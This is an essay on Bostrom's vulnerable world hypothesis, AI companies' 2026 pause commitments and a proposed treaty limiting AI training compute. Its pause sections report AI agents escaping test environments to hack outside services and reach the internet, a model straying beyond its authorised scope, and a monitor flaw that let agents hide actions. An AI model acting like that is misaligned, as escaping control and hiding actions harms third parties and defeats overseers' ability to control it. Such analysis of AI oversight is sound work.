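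People might still prevent a catastrophe while the vulnerability remained. Bostrom calls this stabilising the world and considers four ways to do it: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because it would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. He thinks the stagnation caused by a successful halt would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to make. He also wants to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls *differential technological development*. Even delaying an invention by a month, rather than preventing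 it forever, could help if the technology brought a substantial risk every month until a defence was ready.

This approach gives limited protection because it mainly affects the order and timing of inventions. It doesn't solve problems that remain once every relevant technology exists, such as a weapon that is still much easier to build than any defence against it. It also requires some idea of which research is dangerous. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up too early on identifying such research. He proposes a map of possible technologies and the links between them, which would let people find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Parts of such a map seem feasible, since engineers can often work out what known physics allows before anyone builds it. But a detailed map of easy ways to cause mass destruction would be as dangerous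 as Szilard's secret, and the unilateralist's curse would apply to everyone who had a copy.

Changing motives would help most when few people have the dangerous ability. Screening the staff of a few laboratories could greatly reduce the risk from a new pathogen in its first years, and better relations between two nuclear powers could prevent a first strike. Changing motives would do far less against a weapon that anyone could make. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. For example, the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Cutting potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then help only if the number needed lay between those figures, and the chance of that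 is about 7.5%.

### Watching everyone

That leaves policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Encryption wouldn't protect a plotter, because the tag's cameras would record whatever he typed.

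Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The 1% figure holds after adjusting output for price differences between countries, but at market exchange rates the share would have been about 1.2%. More importantly, the $140 is a price he supposes the technology might reach, and he doesn't estimate what such a system would cost to build now. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

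The system would also have to avoid accusing too many innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit while constantly judging the behaviour of 8 billion people, the system could wrongly condemn no more than one person in 10,000.

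One country that refused to take part could defeat the scheme if a single pathogen released there could kill billions. Bostrom therefore thinks that some type-1 vulnerabilities would require a global authority able to compel states to monitor their citizens. Domestic surveillance might be useless or harmful against a safe first strike, because the government running it would also be the one tempted to attack. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep an arsenal of its own to deter a breakout. Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency could stabilise the world as well as a world government could.

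Waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system could leave too little time, because the system would take years to build and the warning might be very short. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to kill millions with it. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is dangerous even if nobody intends to switch it on.

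### Could protection replace surveillance?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that surveillance is only one possible antidote. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically strengthened immune systems might stop an engineered pandemic. If bombs were easy to make, people could build stronger buildings and live farther apart. The essay recommends faster and broader research, because when more inventions arrive at once, an antidote is more likely to come before the weapon or along with it. Faster progress would also shorten the wait for an antidote that came later. Doubling the speed of all research, for example, would cut a ten-year wait to five.

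But the speed of research is only part of the problem. A commenter on the essay replied that discovering a defence is different from deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the defence may have to work everywhere all the time. If scientists discover a pathogen and its vaccine on the same day, and an attacker needs one year to prepare while governments need six years to vaccinate the world, people are vulnerable to an attack for five years. Faster research wouldn't change that unless it also sped up vaccination.

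Another commenter argued that the objection misses Bostrom's point, because a technology that vaccines or masks could defeat would not be a black ball. The essayist replied that this makes the need for surveillance true by definition. Both are partly right. The hypothesis concerns what happens by default, so it doesn't rule out a defence that people develop later, and Bostrom says that protective technology can close a vulnerability. But he is right that nobody can count on having such a defence in time.

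Whether a defence is possible probably depends on the technology. Nielsen points out that a pathogen's danger depends partly on the immunity people already have, so the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a cheap and easy method can cause a catastrophe. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) adds that some methods might be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. His extreme example is a simple recipe for making a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. People could survive such a recipe only by preventing the research that leads to it.

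### When the enforcer is the catastrophe

A government strong enough to enforce the ban might do more harm than the banned technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states have committed many of the worst mass killings in history, including those of the Khmer Rouge, who killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world state would want to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its rivals. It would probably also develop dangerous technologies itself, since it would need advanced AI to watch everyone and powerful weapons to put down revolts.

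The essay also gives a reason to doubt that such a state would use its powers well. Bostrom says effective global governance would make it trivial to stop states from using a black ball destructively. But governments already have the power to end fossil fuel subsidies, and many still pay them because influential groups benefit. Such groups could also capture a world government, and nobody outside it could correct the mistake.

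Surveillance might even create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims against humanity. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If monitoring stopped 90% of attacks but oppression made people ten times as likely to attempt one, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. Ćirković supports his suggestion with the novel and general studies of totalitarianism, but doesn't measure how large the effect might be. His argument is a reason to study the effect before building a surveillance system, but it doesn't show that surveillance would fail.

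Bostrom grants much of this. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He answers that technical safeguards could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the recordings, and that a system built carefully in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. He also thinks some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

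That last claim depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a type-1 vulnerability will devastate civilisation, and that universal surveillance would prevent three-quarters of such disasters. Surveillance would then remove 15 percentage points of risk, but it would do more harm than good on average if it had more than a 15% chance of producing an equally bad tyranny. The acceptable chance is lower if the tyranny would be worse than the disaster. It could well be, since civilisation might recover from losing 15% of its people, while a world government that could see every conspiracy as it formed might last indefinitely.

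### Analysis or advice?

Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He says that the paper offers no judgment on whether the arguments for these measures outweigh those against. Futurism overstated his position in its report on his TED talk in April 2019, which said his paper argues that mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity. Ćirković opposes the panopticon but defends Bostrom against critics who read him as a straightforward advocate of it.

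The misreading is understandable, though. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of these measures because, he says, people already know them well. He also writes that a general ability to survive inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance. A reader who expects such an invention will take that as a recommendation.

His practical suggestions are much milder. He would start with the fields where black balls seem most likely, particularly biotechnology, by tightening background checks on laboratory staff and tracking important equipment. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make it to order. These measures reduce the number of people who could make such a weapon. If that number fell from a million to 10,000, and each person had the same one-in-a-million chance of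 using it, the yearly risk would fall from about 63% to about 1% without requiring anyone to wear a camera. But the measures would not stop the bomb made from glass and a battery, because they only work when a weapon requires something scarce, such as a specialised machine or years of training.

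## AI companies' promises to pause

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, so pausing AI development, unlike banning Bostrom's easy bomb, would not require watching billions of people. But each company would have to stop even though its rivals might continue.

The best-known request for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in March 2023. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

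In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth taking time to study.

### Promising to stop later

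In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own safety policies.

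Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued for this approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. Companies would agree more readily because they would be giving up possible future profits instead of present ones. Governments could then turn the voluntary promises into law. This has partly happened. GovAI notes that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But California's law mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety policies and report serious incidents, so a company can still choose a weaker policy.

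These promises were easy to get because the thresholds were distant, but that also made them unreliable. A company gives up little when it promises to stop at a distant threshold, and much more if it keeps the promise once the threshold is close. One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that the policies had no way of handling a race, and that Anthropic's allowed it to break its commitments if it feared losing to a less careful competitor. Another worried that companies would reinterpret their conditions "when it really counts", and suggested that a company have one policy it would follow alone and stricter ones it would follow if others agreed to do the same.

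### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause when it adopted version 3.0 of its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

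The difference is clearest for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use it, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of how its models behave, and published reports on the results. It does not promise to stop if this work falls short of the recommendation.

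Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* recounts that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

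The argument has some force, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. It also depends on rivals going on just as fast after the careful company paused. They might slow down instead, because they would have one fewer competitor to worry about and less new work to copy. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between keeping and breaking it.

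The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix with a conditional version of the promise. It covers "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards and delay until it has done so.

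Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. The second promise could help if every company made it. Once all of them were careful and could prove it, the promise would require each to stay careful. But a single careless company, or doubt about what a rival was doing, would release the others from it.

Critics focused on the loss of the unconditional promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to stop only when others did, it could have written that in the first place.

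Anthropic's new policy includes measures that make a decision to go ahead more visible, though they don't oblige it to stop. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are already creating much of the danger, its board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to ask for outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

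### The pauses that happened

OpenAI paused some of its work within six months of that change. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

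OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down: preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned one stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

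OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great. Part of the cost is permanent, because its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring raises a serious alarm and they cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause itself on 18 August and named no outside body that had confirmed it. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI systems, each had a researcher at the company from 21 July to 11 August, but they were studying its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could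 remove sensitive information. The evaluators still found a serious flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The public again had to rely largely on the company's own account.

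OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

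The public did not learn this until OpenAI announced it on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had found in the summer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI found different flaws during the September pause, and outsiders had no independent confirmation that those had been fixed either.

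OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but held it back because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had withheld the model to meet its safety standards, but set no release date. Outsiders cannot easily see how a company uses a model internally, even when they can easily tell that the company has not released it.

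Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that small-scale research continues. The company wants to use the time to better protect the model against theft and improve its *alignment*, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In January, Anthropic itself will judge its progress and extend the delay if it is dissatisfied.

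### What the companies gave up

These pauses count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested early in 2026 that a single company could not do so without help from regulators. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped important work without a law or an agreement requiring it. Not all of their rivals followed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, says Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November.

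But OpenAI had self-interested reasons to pause. A company whose software attacks other businesses risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A selfish company might well have stopped to fix that problem, but it would have much less reason to stop for a danger that had not yet caused an accident or that would mostly harm other people.

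Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Some of this still serves the company's interests, since preventing the theft of its next model would protect its most valuable property. Better alignment would help Anthropic sell the model, but it would also protect people who never use it.

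The pauses were also short. OpenAI paused for 14 days and then for 11. Anthropic planned to pause for six weeks, about a quarter of the six months requested in the 2023 letter. That letter called for every laboratory to stop at once, but in 2026 each company chose its own dates and which work to stop.

A short pause can still be useful if it lasts long enough to fix the problem, and OpenAI's agents found real escape routes during the September pause. Hubinger had argued that a pause should end when a company meets a stated safety condition. OpenAI moved closer to this on 28 September, three days before it resumed training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write a structured argument about the risks before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It treats a rigorous version as a goal to work towards, because AI is harder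 to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power. If the company decides whether its argument is good enough, competition can still influence that decision.

None of these cases shows what a company would do if the repairs took a year and a rival was about to overtake it.

### Why ask for a rule you won't keep alone?

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, every company would rather they all pause than all race, but none gains by pausing alone. Each would therefore sincerely support a rule that binds them all, while refusing to pause by itself. Each would also be tempted to break the rule in secret, so its support doesn't show that it would comply without inspections and penalties.

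In 2026, both employees and executives called for a coordinated slowdown. Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and Amodei adopted the phrase for his September essay. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face should alarm every company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

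Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with employee-like access, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

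His main rivals responded warmly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers but do nothing about agents that escape during training, as OpenAI's did. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

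Self-interest could explain some of this enthusiasm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's position. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection does not show that Amodei is insincere, because a leader who feared a catastrophe could ask for the same rule as one who wanted to protect his lead.

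On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press said it was meant to "self-police" AI development. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might give companies some of the evidence they need to trust one another, but the accord's main provisions do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

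Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

### A waiting period written into law

By November, Amodei was asking for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He wants American law to require outside testing and to let officials block the training or use of a model that lacks adequate safeguards. He also proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security research.

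The wait would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If each new model took 30 days to build and needed the previous model's help, a company could build about 12 models a year without a wait, about eight with a 14-day wait and only three with a 90-day wait. If each model took 300 days, even a 90-day wait would reduce the rate only from about 1.2 models a year to 0.9. The wait would slow a company less than these figures suggest, because older models could keep working during it. Enforcing the wait would require evaluators who could see what each model was doing inside the company, which is much harder to observe than a release date.

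Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence.

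An American law could restrain Anthropic's closest competitors, but it could not make Chinese developers wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each 90-day wait delayed an American company by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead.

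## A treaty to halt superintelligence

A rule that slowed both American and Chinese developers would need China's agreement. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a detailed draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban superintelligence worldwide, potentially for decades. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The researchers who drafted the agreement think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but bound nobody else, the next developer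 would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

### What the treaty would forbid

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they settled for limiting the computation used in training because inspectors can measure it.

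They count computation in floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The rules for a new model depend on how many operations its training needs:

- Above 10^24 operations, the treaty forbids the training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
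- Below 10^22, anyone may go ahead without permission.

The treaty would allow existing models to receive up to 10^23 operations of further training. Many of these models are free to download, so no government could take them back, but this limit would stop developers from greatly improving them.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The drafters set it low to leave a margin, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. People could keep using existing chatbots, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

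### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. They could admit others later. Only the council could amend the treaty, although other countries could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. The drafters argue that only these two governments' participation is indispensable, and that a small council can react faster.

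Other countries would join partly to get chips. Normally, members could buy AI chips from one another and would refuse to sell them to non-members. This would also benefit China, whose access to advanced chips the United States now restricts. The rules for chip-making equipment would be stricter because a factory can keep producing chips for years after its owner leaves the treaty.

Taiwan complicates the treaty because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, but most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

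### Finding and watching the chips

The draft treaty measures computing capacity against the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility and accept monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to locate and register these clusters, but the owners could keep them. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass that limit in less than three hours.

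The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, and the drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For those, governments would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, informants and offers to buy the chips. New chips would be easier to track, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones.

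Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, because the treaty allows companies to run finished models but restricts training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several methods. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Alternatively, an operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the log was accurate. The operator would then have to show that any chip time missing from the log was too short for a forbidden training run.

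That is a demanding standard. A centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. To rule out a forbidden run during a 30-day month, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of its chip time. If the operator could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7%.

Scher and Thiergart say most of these methods need years of further research. But physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, since inspectors inside a building can already count the chips and install cameras. Rerunning jobs is harder because it requires a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off.

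### Limits on research

Controlling chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training methods designed to avoid monitoring. Members could not fund, publish or teach research that the technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

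Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics of the field. The drafters concede that exploring a different approach to AI might take only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

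Members would also offer asylum to anyone who revealed a violation. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an AI researcher might have a stronger reason to speak out than they did, because a secret project could kill the researcher's own family.

### Penalties, withdrawal and an end

A member that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days. The council could then send inspectors, and the suspected country would have to admit them within 24 hours. If they found a violation, the council could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country outside the treaty. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

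A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse. The drafters acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea, which kept its bomb despite sanctions. The problem would be much worse if the United States or China left, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

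The treaty has no end date. The drafters suggest that members might lift the ban once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Members might also require strong protection against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop superintelligence.

Carlsmith warns against setting the standards for ending a pause too high. Because delay has its own downsides, he thinks the decision should depend on how much safety another year would add. He would prefer that each advance be approved separately, based on a new safety case like those OpenAI has proposed.

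But somebody has to judge those safety cases. A national regulator can study one company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. An international regulator would probably employ both Americans and Chinese, and each government would expect its secrets to reach the other. Leaked secrets could help a hidden project, which would shorten the time the treaty could safely last. Carlsmith sees no easy solution. The draft treaty mostly postpones this problem, because it stops advances instead of approving them.

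### A race between two countries

A treaty needs less enforcement if its members already want to hold back. Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries to show when they might. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order it leads. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither country rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and if humanity survives, neither country dominates the world.

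Carlsmith doesn't assign values to these worlds, but doing so makes the choice clearer. Let extinction be worth 0 and a world led by your country be worth 1, and let *s* be the value of a shared world. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth 0.9*s*. You should hold back when

*s* > 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9.

A government therefore has no reason to break a treaty its rival is keeping if it values a shared world more than about 56% as much as a world it leads.

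But if your rival rushes, holding back leaves you a 40% chance of surviving in a world led by your rival. Winning the race would give you a 50% chance of surviving in a better world, so rushing is the better choice if you have any chance of winning. The table gives your average payoff if a shared world is worth 0.75, a world led by your rival is worth 0.5, and each country is equally likely to win a race.

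| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **You rush** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

These payoffs make the race a stag hunt. A government does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that its rival will too. If a shared world is worth only 0.6, it needs to be about 79% sure. Carlsmith adds that suspicion can be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race first.

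The incentive to hold back could be stronger still. If two countries rush, either one's system might escape control, so the combined danger could exceed the danger from one. Suppose two rushing countries create an 80% chance of extinction. If one country rushes, the other then gets 0.15 from rushing too and 0.20 from holding back. Each country should therefore hold back, whatever it expects the other to do.

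### When one side doesn't believe in the danger

These incentives depend on what each government believes about the danger. Suppose your rival thinks there is only a 2% chance of extinction, whether or not anyone rushes. If you hold back, it values rushing at 0.98 and restraint at 0.735, so it rushes. It would also rush if you rushed. Once you realise this, your best reply is to rush too, even though you believe in the danger.

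A sceptical government might still sign the treaty if it expected to lose an open race. With a 30% chance of winning, it would value the race at about 0.64, less than the 0.735 it gets if both countries hold back. Carlsmith suggests that governments unconvinced by the danger of losing control might also accept restraint to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. But a sceptic that signed for this reason would still gain by cheating. A sceptic with a 60% chance of winning would not want to sign, since it would value the race at about 0.78. American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, so Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing.

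Moderate concern may not be enough either. If a government thinks rushing carries a 10% chance of extinction and mutual restraint a 2% chance, it should hold back only if it values a shared world more than about 92% as much as a world it leads. Leaders who consider extinction far worse than coming second plausibly would, because they would value any world in which people survive almost as much as one they lead. Leaders who consider defeat almost as bad as extinction would race. MIRI's claim that a 10% risk should be enough to motivate a halt therefore depends on how governments compare extinction with defeat.

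Enforcement can make up for some disbelief. In the example with the 2% risk, the sceptic gains 0.245 by rushing while you hold back. If getting stopped would leave it with nothing, a 25% chance of that would remove its reason to cheat. Real penalties are usually milder, though, so the chance would have to be higher.

### Where enforcement could fail

States outside the treaty or secret projects in member states could defeat the ban. The drafters therefore think leaders might eventually have to choose between risking that a secret project succeeds and taking the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. States outside the treaty would have trouble getting chips, but a secret American or Chinese project would be more dangerous because those governments already have chips and skilled engineers.

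China and the United States could also veto challenge inspections on their own soil, because the draft treaty requires the whole council to approve them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is stronger: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Using a veto would at least arouse suspicion, and both governments would continue their own spying. But the veto power would recreate the obstacle that Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

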